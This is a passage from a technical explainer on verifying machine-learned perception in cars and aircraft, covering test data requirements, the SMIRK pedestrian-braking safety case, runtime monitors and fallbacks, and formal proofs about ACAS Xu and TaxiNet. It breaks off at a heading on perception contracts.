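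Offline scores are more dependable for comparing versions of the same design. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research which found that offline error and closed-loop failures fall together within one family of models, but that this relationship does not hold between families. A team can therefore use offline scores to find situations where its detector performs poorly and to choose between versions of it, but needs closed-loop tests to decide whether the car is safe.

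### What the data must contain

Training examples take the place of a written specification, so the team has to specify which conditions the examples cover, in which combinations and in what numbers.

The requirement determines how much test data the team needs. Suppose a detector must have a recall of at least 93 percent in every situation, and its true recall is 95 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that the detector meets the requirement, the team needs about 900 independent people in each situation. BDD100K's validation images had 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Filming one person for 900 frames doesn't help much, because the frames are nearly identical.

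A team can estimate how much training data it needs by plotting a learning curve, which shows how the error falls as the amount of data grows. The error often falls roughly as a power of the amount. If a detector misses 8 percent of people after training on 10,000 images and 4 percent after 40,000, it would need about 160,000 images to reach 2 percent and 640,000 to reach 1 percent if the trend continues, but the curve may flatten earlier. Plotting a separate curve for each situation also helps. If the curve for fog is already flat, more images of fog probably won't help, and the team should look for a problem with the camera or the labels.

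Label errors also limit what a test can show. Suppose annotators overlook 1 percent of the people in the images. When the detector finds one of these overlooked people, the test counts a false detection, so the team cannot check a requirement of at most one false detection per 1,000 images. If the detector misses the same distant person as the annotators, the test does not count the miss. A team can estimate the label error rate by having two people label the same sample independently.

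A high score may also come from a spurious cue, like the snow that helped a network tell bears from dogs. The team tests for a suspected cue by changing it and keeping the object, for example by showing the network dogs in the snow. This method can't find cues that nobody suspects. For the lane detector, engineers could edit the paint out of an image but leave the guard rail. If the detector still reports a lane line, it is probably relying on the rail.

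Teams should also keep the final test data away from the developers. Each time developers choose a version because it does well on a test set, that set becomes a less independent check, even if they never train on it.

Finally, detectors attach a confidence to each detection, and the rest of the system may rely on it. The confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the detections with a confidence of 0.9 are real. To check this, the team groups detections by confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of real detections in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Like recall, calibration needs checking in each situation. If 91 percent of the detections with a confidence of 0.9 are real in clear weather but only 50 percent are real in fog, the overall share is still close to 90 percent when fog is rare. Calibration also doesn't account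 for missed objects, because the detector attaches a confidence only to what it reports.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies most of these steps to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator, and reports the results. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that look too different from the training data. If the object passes both checks and a simple plausibility test, the car brakes.

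The ODD is deliberately small, limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds of up to 70 kilometres per hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards: failing to detect a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. It adapted most of its numerical requirements from earlier work, including the pedestrian study by Gauerhof and colleagues, rather than deriving them from a safety target for this car.

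The data must be relevant (images of the right kind of road from the right camera position), complete (every type of pedestrian, angle and distance from 10 to 100 metres), balanced (by age and gender) and accurate (bounding boxes no more than 10 percent too large). A table links each of these data requirements to the safety requirements it supports.

The team then generated the data with scripts. Each of eight human figures appears in 616 scenarios. In 560 of these, the figure crosses the road, combining four speeds, seven angles, ten distances and two directions. In the other 56, it walks or runs along the road. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes, such as cones, that the car should not brake for. The proportions of men, women and children roughly match those in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, except that the share of women is higher.

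Borg and colleagues split the data by figure, so the network never saw the people in the test sets during training. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the final test on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker and two shapes.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
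| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, below the limit of 50. The percentage in the first row is calculated over all images, including those with nobody in them, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3 percent.

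The final results show misses in 2.3 percent of sequences, which is more than the 1 percent that the written requirement allows. Borg and colleagues still conclude that the component meets every requirement, but their results table uses a limit of 3 percent.

The network alone made too many false detections. The team had set its confidence threshold at 0.448 to give a false detection rate of 0.1 percent on the development data, but the rate was 0.42 percent on the developers' own test set and 0.21 percent on the final test set. In many of these errors, the network mistook a cone, sphere or pyramid for a person. Only scripted objects appear on the road in the simulator, and only 0.23 percent of the development images contained a geometric shape, always a cylinder. The network could therefore do well in training by treating almost anything on the road as a person.

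The anomaly detector solved this problem by rejecting all the shapes, but it also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number missed within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The results for each figure show which pedestrians were missed.

| Figure (all distances) | Missed by the network alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

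Borg and colleagues looked more closely at the images of the child, which seems to be the main problem. Almost all of the misses were at more than 80 metres, outside the range of the requirements. Within 50 metres, the component missed the child in only 0.81 percent of images.

The road worker is the more serious case. He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, all of them within 50 metres. The test set has about 29,000 images of him at that range, so the component missed him in almost 9 percent of them. This exceeds the 7 percent limit, although the average for all three figures is only 3.2 percent. The component probably missed him because nobody in the development data wore work clothes. The dataset as a whole includes every type of pedestrian, as the specification requires, but the training part has no road worker. Such errors persist because the system ignores an object in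 all later frames once the anomaly detector has rejected it.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions to cover every pair of values. SMIRK avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second before the collision. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, which started at 16.00 metres per second, hit her at 15.99. Full braking over that distance should have removed most of the speed, so something seems to have delayed the brakes, but Borg and colleagues do not investigate this.

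The system tests did not reveal the problem with the road worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and the team ran each of those four again with slightly different values, making eight runs in all. Even if the component failed to recognise him in 9 percent of scenarios, all eight runs would succeed nearly half the time.

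## What can limit the component while the system runs?

A detector that has passed its tests will still make errors on the road, so engineers add parts that limit the harm. Some of these parts restrict the commands that reach the steering and brakes, regardless of the detector's output. Others, like SMIRK's anomaly detector, determine whether the system should rely on that output.

### Switching to a fallback

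The simplest restriction is a fixed cap, which is easy to check. A designer could limit the lane-centring car's sideways acceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared. Given a wrong lane position, the car would then need almost 2 seconds to move 95 centimetres sideways, compared with 0.8 seconds at the original limit of 3. But a car also accelerates sideways when it follows a bend, so a cap strict enough for straight roads would prevent a car travelling at 31 metres per second from following any bend with a radius below about 1,900 metres.

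Runtime assurance limits a component according to the situation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that pairs a primary controller, which may be too complex to verify fully, with a separate safety mechanism. The mechanism passes on the controller's commands unless they would endanger the system. It doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the mechanism again.

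In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control from the primary controller to a trusted fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't need to provide the same functions as the primary controller. It can therefore be much simpler, and in a car it may only need to bring the vehicle to a stop.

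Switching to the fallback early enough is difficult. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary truck, and its fallback takes 0.5 seconds to act and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33 metres while braking, or 43 metres altogether. At 42 metres from the truck, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the fallback can no longer prevent a collision. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The monitor has to switch before the system leaves that region. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at any check where the distance is below about 45 metres.

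These distances depend on the road conditions and the braking delay. If a wet road halves the car's deceleration, it needs 77 metres to stop. If the design delays braking by an extra second, as Uber's did, the car needs 63 metres on a dry road.

Fighter aircraft use this approach. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system continually predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain. The primary controller here was a person, but the same logic applies to a neural network.

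Engineers don't always have to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead. The system always stores a plan that has passed the check and ends in a safe state, and it follows that plan if the fallback's next one fails the check. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The check still has to be trustworthy. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) stresses that developers must build the monitors for Volocopter's electric aircraft to strict aeronautical standards because the aircraft's safety depends on them.

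The designer must also decide when to return control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the fallback keeps control permanently in the traditional Simplex design, and proposes a version that can switch back. Auto GCAS returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A monitor that switches back too readily can make a car alternate between accelerating and braking hard.

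### Making the smallest correction

A safety filter avoids abrupt switching by changing an unsafe command only as much as it has to. The designer first chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, ignoring the braking delay, this could be

h = d − v² ÷ (2 × 6)

where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. Here, h is the distance that would be left over after full braking. The control barrier condition then limits how fast h may fall:

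rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α is positive. When the car has plenty of distance to spare, h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does, so the car can't cross the edge of the safe region. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the primary controller requested, by minimising (command − requested command)².

For this car, the condition limits the acceleration to 6 × (αh ÷ v − 1). The table shows the limit at 20 metres per second with α = 0.5 per second.

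| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance (h) | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 66.7 m | 4 m/s² |
| 73.3 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | −2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −5 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the primary controller commands a constant speed, the filter starts to brake gently at 73 metres. A Simplex monitor with the same assumptions would do nothing until 33 metres and then brake fully. The designer can adjust how early and how hard the filter brakes by changing α. With α = 2, the filter would not intervene until 43 metres and would then have to brake harder.

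The guarantee holds only if at least one available command meets the condition at all times. In this example full braking does, because it keeps h constant. But if a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, a car 60 metres from the obstacle cannot stop in time, while the filter still calculates 26.7 metres to spare. Hobbs and colleagues discuss adding noise terms to the model to allow for such differences between the model and reality, which makes the filter more cautious. They also note that the main difficulty with this method is finding a large safe region. This is easy for a car on a straight road, but much harder for a system with many interacting variables.

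### Storing the corrections in advance

The networks in the aircraft collision avoidance system PYCASX only compress an existing table, so engineers know the right output for every input on a grid. They can therefore find all the errors on the grid before release and store the corrections, a design known as a safety net.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network disagreed with the table. In operation, the system checks the stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none.

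| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs more corrections.

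Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more that a full table would need, but their own tables are much smaller prototypes. The horizontal one, for example, fixes the speed of both aircraft. A plain list of the advice in grid order, with one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, in each case less than the safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. So the experiment shows that the corrections work, but it doesn't yet show that the networks are worth using.

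A system that uses networks certainly needs the corrections. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) tested five widely used networks for the horizontal system. They agreed with the table on 92 to 99 percent of the states that needed no manoeuvre, but on only 57 to 70 percent of those that did. Most states need no manoeuvre, so an average over all states would hide the weaker agreement on the rest. The paper proposes dropping the networks and storing the table as a decision diagram, which saves space by merging identical branches and reproduces every entry exactly.

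A safety net also leaves some errors uncorrected. Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds to the nearest one. The guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by this rounding, by mistakes in the table or by false position reports. The method also needs a complete list of inputs with their correct outputs, which rules out cameras, because even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

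### Where the monitor gets its information

A monitor can only protect a system if it has accurate information about the world. Auto GCAS has an advantage because the ground does not move, so it can compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. It also checks its inputs, since a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

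No stored map shows where other vehicles are, so the braking monitor needs a live estimate of the distance to the truck. If that estimate comes from the same camera detector that the primary controller uses, the monitor will raise no alarm when the detector misses the truck. If the detector places the truck 5 metres too far away, the car brakes 5 metres too late and hits it at almost 8 metres per second. Even a mathematically correct filter cannot prevent this collision, because it uses the wrong distance.

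The National Academies describe the same circularity in monitors that check whether a car is inside its ODD. If a car is limited to freeways in good weather, its monitor can use satellite positioning to identify the road, but it may need computer vision to recognise fog, and errors in that vision component then cause errors in the monitor.

The usual remedy is a second source of information that fails for different reasons. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that copies or alternative versions of a learned component can still share faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. For example, a simple program could brake for any solid cluster of lidar points in the car's path without classifying it. In Tempe, such a program would not have needed to classify the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle. But it might also brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag.

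The benefit of using two sources depends on how independent their failures are. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss one in a million. If heavy rain or another shared cause makes the lidar miss 10 percent of the obstacles the camera misses, both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

The lane-centring car has fewer alternatives. Radar can't detect flat paint, and ordinary satellite positioning is accurate only to within a few metres, while the car has 95 centimetres to spare. The monitor can still check whether the detector's output is plausible. If the lane is 3.7 metres wide, two lines detected 3 metres apart can't both be right. This check would often catch a tar strip mistaken for one of the lines, but not an error that shifted both lines by the same amount.

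### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Other monitors check for signs that the component is in a situation it can't handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides these monitors into three types by what they detect.

| Type of monitor | What it detects | Example for the lane detector |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Conditions that the design excludes | Rain above 4 mm per hour |
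| Out-of-distribution | Inputs unlike the training data | An unfamiliar pattern of road repairs |
| Out-of-model-scope | Inputs that the component gets wrong | A faded line that it misses, although the training data contained similar lines |

A monitor detects novelty by measuring how unusual an input is. It can compare an image's brightness with that of the training images, or the network's internal response to the image with its responses to those images. Some monitors use a second network that has learned to compress and rebuild training images, and treat an image as unfamiliar if this second network rebuilds it poorly.

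Novelty is only a rough guide to error because, as Dario and colleagues note, a component can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, rejected many images of the road worker that the network had recognised correctly. A detector can also accept inputs it should reject. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the features that help with its training task, so if a new object differs from the known ones in some other respect, its internal representation may look normal.

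Even a detector with few errors can produce mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare. For example, if a car is outside its ODD in one frame out of 10,000, and a monitor detects 95 percent of these frames but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of the others, most of its alarms will be false.

| In a million frames | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 outside the ODD | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 inside the ODD | 49,995 | 949,905 |

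Of the 50,090 alarms, 99.8 percent are false. At 30 frames a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 0.7 seconds, so nobody could use it to stop a car. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.01 percent for even half of the alarms to be real.

Waiting for three alarms in a row is likely to reduce false alarms much less than it would if they were independent, because false alarms, like detection errors, tend to persist from frame to frame. If they were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.05³, or about 0.013 percent.

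### A monitor in flight

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a German Aerospace Center test of an ODD monitor on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network processes images from a downward-facing camera, and the aircraft aborts the landing if the network detects people on the landing site. The test used puppets in place of people.

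The team set narrower limits for the detector than for the aircraft.

| Quantity | Aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

People cover fewer pixels when the camera is higher, fast flight can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes how people appear. The monitor also measures each image's brightness, saturation, disorder and number of edges. It compares these values with fixed limits, to reject very dark or blurred images, and with the distribution of the same values in the training data.

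This design avoids much of the circularity, because altitude, speed and angle come from ordinary instruments and the image measurements are simple calculations. Torens and colleagues conclude from the flights that such monitoring can support both performance and safety. However, the flights were in an easy setting, in good daylight over a small part of an airfield with a uniform background. They chose the limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. These limits put the detector outside its ODD for the last 20 metres of the descent, when somebody could still walk onto the landing site, so the aircraft would need another way to detect people there.

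### Predicting danger instead of error

Many component errors are harmless. If a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, it will still keep its distance. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand therefore built monitors that predict whether the whole system is about to break a safety requirement (*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, 2024).

Their main test used a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline and within 5 degrees of its direction. The monitor takes the network's recent outputs, the aircraft's actual recent deviations and conditions such as cloud cover, and forecasts a range of possible deviations for the next three seconds. It can raise an alarm when the middle of this range crosses the limit or, more cautiously,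 when only the worst 0.5 percent of it does. The table gives the results for the best of four forecasting models. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Requirement | Alarm based on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centreline | Middle forecast | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance from centreline | Near-worst forecast | Almost 100% | 92.4% |
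| Direction | Middle forecast | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Direction | Near-worst forecast | 93.2% | 30.8% |

The distance results are impressive but probably overstate how well the monitor predicts violations. In many simulations, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, and it is then easy to predict that the aircraft will still be too far away in three seconds. The direction results may better indicate how hard it is to predict a new violation.

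Violations also occurred in 52 percent of the test scenarios for distance and 22 percent for direction, but they should be far rarer in real use. If they were 100 times rarer relative to normal operation and the monitor was otherwise just as good, the cautious setting's precision would fall from 92 to about 11 percent for distance, and from 31 to about 0.4 percent for direction.

The monitor also needs the aircraft's actual deviation from the centreline, which Sharifi and colleagues obtain from position data. An aircraft with an accurate independent measurement of its deviation could use it to steer, or at least to check the network directly. The method is more useful where that measurement is too slow or intermittent for steering, but the method's accuracy would then need retesting with the poorer data.

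### When the fallback is dangerous too

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do. The lane-centring car could stop in its lane, but from 31 metres per second this takes 5.2 seconds and 80 metres even if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it takes 15.5 seconds and 240 metres. The car has to stay in its lane while it brakes, but the alarm may have gone off because the lane detector failed, and the tracker can extrapolate for only 0.94 seconds. The fallback therefore needs its own way to find the lane, such as a second detector with a different design or a detailed map. Handing over to the driver avoids this problem only if the driver is paying attention.

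Braking also endangers the people behind. If a car is following one second behind at the same speed, its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, the following car will hit the lane-centring car at a relative speed of 9 metres per second. Once stopped, the lane-centring car is an obstacle on a 70 mph road.

Because an unnecessary stop can cause a crash, the designer has to limit false alarms. Suppose one unnecessary stop in 10,000 leads to a serious crash, and the design allows one such crash in 100 million hours. The car may then make an unnecessary stop at most once in 10,000 hours. At 100 frames a second, that is one in 3.6 billion frames. A frame-by-frame novelty detector raises false alarms far more often than this, so it should trigger a milder response than a stop.

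Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. By slowing down as it approaches, the car may get a clear enough view to recognise the object. It also gains more room for error, since slowing from 31 to 22 metres per second halves the braking distance. The car can then come to a full stop only if it still can't identify the object.

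The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements with these risks in mind: first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and then to prevent collisions. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery. To decide what counted as interference, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off, so intervening earlier for extra safety could have left them without protection.

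Two fallbacks can also conflict, such as one that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of a forbidden zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent threat first, so the aircraft may enter the forbidden zone to avoid the ground. A single fallback that accounts for both threats can find a better manoeuvre, but it is more expensive and takes longer to develop.

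A complex fallback can be safer than a simple one. When a drone fails over a town, it can open a parachute, which needs no learned component but may bring it down on a busy road. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a drone that instead uses onboard sensors and learned components to find a safe landing area, with monitors to check those components. This appeared to be much safer than the parachute in the paper's evaluation. However, this fallback depends on learned perception, so the drone may still need the parachute if the monitors reject every landing area.

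## What can be proved about the whole system?

Unlike testing, a proof can cover every case within stated limits, including combinations that nobody has thought to try. To prove that a system is safe, engineers need a property to prove, such as "the car never leaves its lane", a mathematical description of each component, and a model of how the environment responds to the system's actions and what the system perceives next. If the model leaves out tar strips, the proof doesn't cover roads that have them.

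### Proofs about a single network

Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Developers compressed its table of advice from more than 2 gigabytes into 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

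Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks, such as that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Their program searches for an input that breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

The search is difficult because of the networks' 300 internal nodes. Each node is either on, passing a positive value through unchanged, or off, replacing a negative value with zero. Once the program fixes which nodes are on, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations.

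Most of these combinations cannot occur. In a two-node network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) for x between 1 and 2, the first node is always on and the second always off, so only one of the four combinations is possible, and the output is x. Reluplex takes advantage of this by letting some nodes temporarily break the on-off rule while it searches for a solution. It repairs them one at a time, and examines a node's two states separately only after repairing that node five times.

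Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Six held for every network they tried. A seventh held for 41 of 45 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on an eighth property. The last two failed. Katz and colleagues judged one failure to be acceptable behaviour, but the other revealed an input for which the network disagreed with the table. The program used rounded arithmetic, with checks to keep the rounding errors small, so its results are not quite strict proofs.

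### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment. A network can correctly advise a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead, yet the turn may come too late, or the next piece of advice may reverse it. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether following the advice prevents collisions.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines that question under assumptions that favour the system: the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows every instruction immediately. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. The encounter is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally while at the same altitude.

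Bak and Tran did not analyse the inside of the networks. They rounded the aircraft's positions to the nearest 500 feet, their speeds to 100 feet per second and their headings to 1.5 degrees. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could simply run the network on each one that mattered. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the possible collisions into small groups. There were 1,267,200.
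2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier positions from which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, which means that the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which means that a normal encounter can end in that collision.

The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the protected aircraft was already moving away from the other aircraft's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180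 degrees. These angles describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network.

Most of the collisions involved a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the protected aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the rounded system was safe. The proof took about 32 minutes. They found another collision at 964 feet per second.

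The proof applies only to the system with rounding, so a developer relying on it has to build the rounding into the aircraft. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran point to known methods for covering the time between checks but did not apply them.

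Random simulation also found collisions, but rarely. In level flight, it found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. In the collisions found across 150 million such encounters, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second.

### Replacing the camera with error rates

Rounding works for ACAS Xu because each network has only five inputs. It can't work for a camera, which can produce far too many different images, and nobody can write an equation for the images it will produce at a given place. Researchers therefore replace the camera and its network with a simpler model.

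One option is to represent the network as a table of error rates. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction.

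They divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. The table shows how often the network gave each heading estimate.

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These rates, together with the steering rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves, form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A standard program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation uses only the table, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

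The published rates and rules imply that an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight ahead makes an unnecessary turn 39 percent of the time. The chance that it has exceeded the heading limit after two steering decisions is about 1 percent. This figure is probably too high, because the model has only three headings, and a second turn in the same direction always breaks the limit. A real aircraft turns gradually and has more opportunities to correct a mistake.

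The model is too optimistic in other ways. It draws the estimate at each step independently, so it leaves out errors that persist across steps because their cause persists. Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a check that accepts 82 percent of images and triggers another picture when it rejects one, and they treated successive rejections as independent too.

The zero in the table is also uncertain. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate could be as high as 0.14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the system's safety but left out transitions that never appeared in the data. In two hours, the calculation could not go beyond four steps. They state that the whole analysis assumes representative images and no distribution shift.

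*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of images matters. The researchers split the same kind of data by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps each. They assumed at least a 90 percent chance that the aircraft started on the line and pointing straight, and took the worst case for the remaining probability.

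| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed data, not separated by lighting | 30.7% |

The risk estimated from the mixed data is ten times the true risk in bright light and just over half the true risk in the dark. The estimates are wrong because the model assumes that the lighting can change at random at every step. Splitting the data lets the model account for some conditions that persist from one step to the next, but only those that the team has identified and labelled.

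Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose the probability of failure in any one period is at most ε, and the aircraft's position at the end of each period always meets the starting condition for the next. Then the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 1 percent, this bound reaches 63 percent after 100 periods, so the rule is useful only when ε is very small.

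### Asking what perception must get right

Another approach is to leave perception out and calculate which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for the taxiing aircraft. They first confirmed that the aircraft stays safe if perception is perfect. Next, they allowed perception to produce any output, and a program worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of outputs that could lead to one. The remaining sequences define the weakest assumption about perception. In the model, the aircraft is guaranteed to stay safe if and only if perception satisfies this assumption.

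For example, suppose the aircraft is to the right of the centreline and heading further right. Three of the network's nine possible reports are safe: the correct one, one that places the aircraft in the centre but still heading right, and one that places it on the right but heading straight. All three make the controller turn left, so the two errors do no harm. This gives the developer a more relevant target than overall accuracy, since the network only has to avoid the errors that cause a dangerous command.

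The assumption is also much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With three ranges of distance, the model has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

However, nobody can prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because that would again require a description of every image the camera might produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest monitoring the assumption at runtime instead. An onboard monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so they derived a version of the assumption that uses only the network's outputs.

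This version works by dead reckoning. Its seven states are the combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach in the model. The monitor calculates where the aircraft should be from its starting point and the command that follows from each report. A gust of wind or a slipping tyre would make this calculation wrong. The proof therefore no longer depends on perfect images, but it depends more heavily on the model of the aircraft's movement. The monitor would also intervene often, because the probability that the network violates the assumption at least once approaches 1 as journeys get longer.

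### Perception contracts

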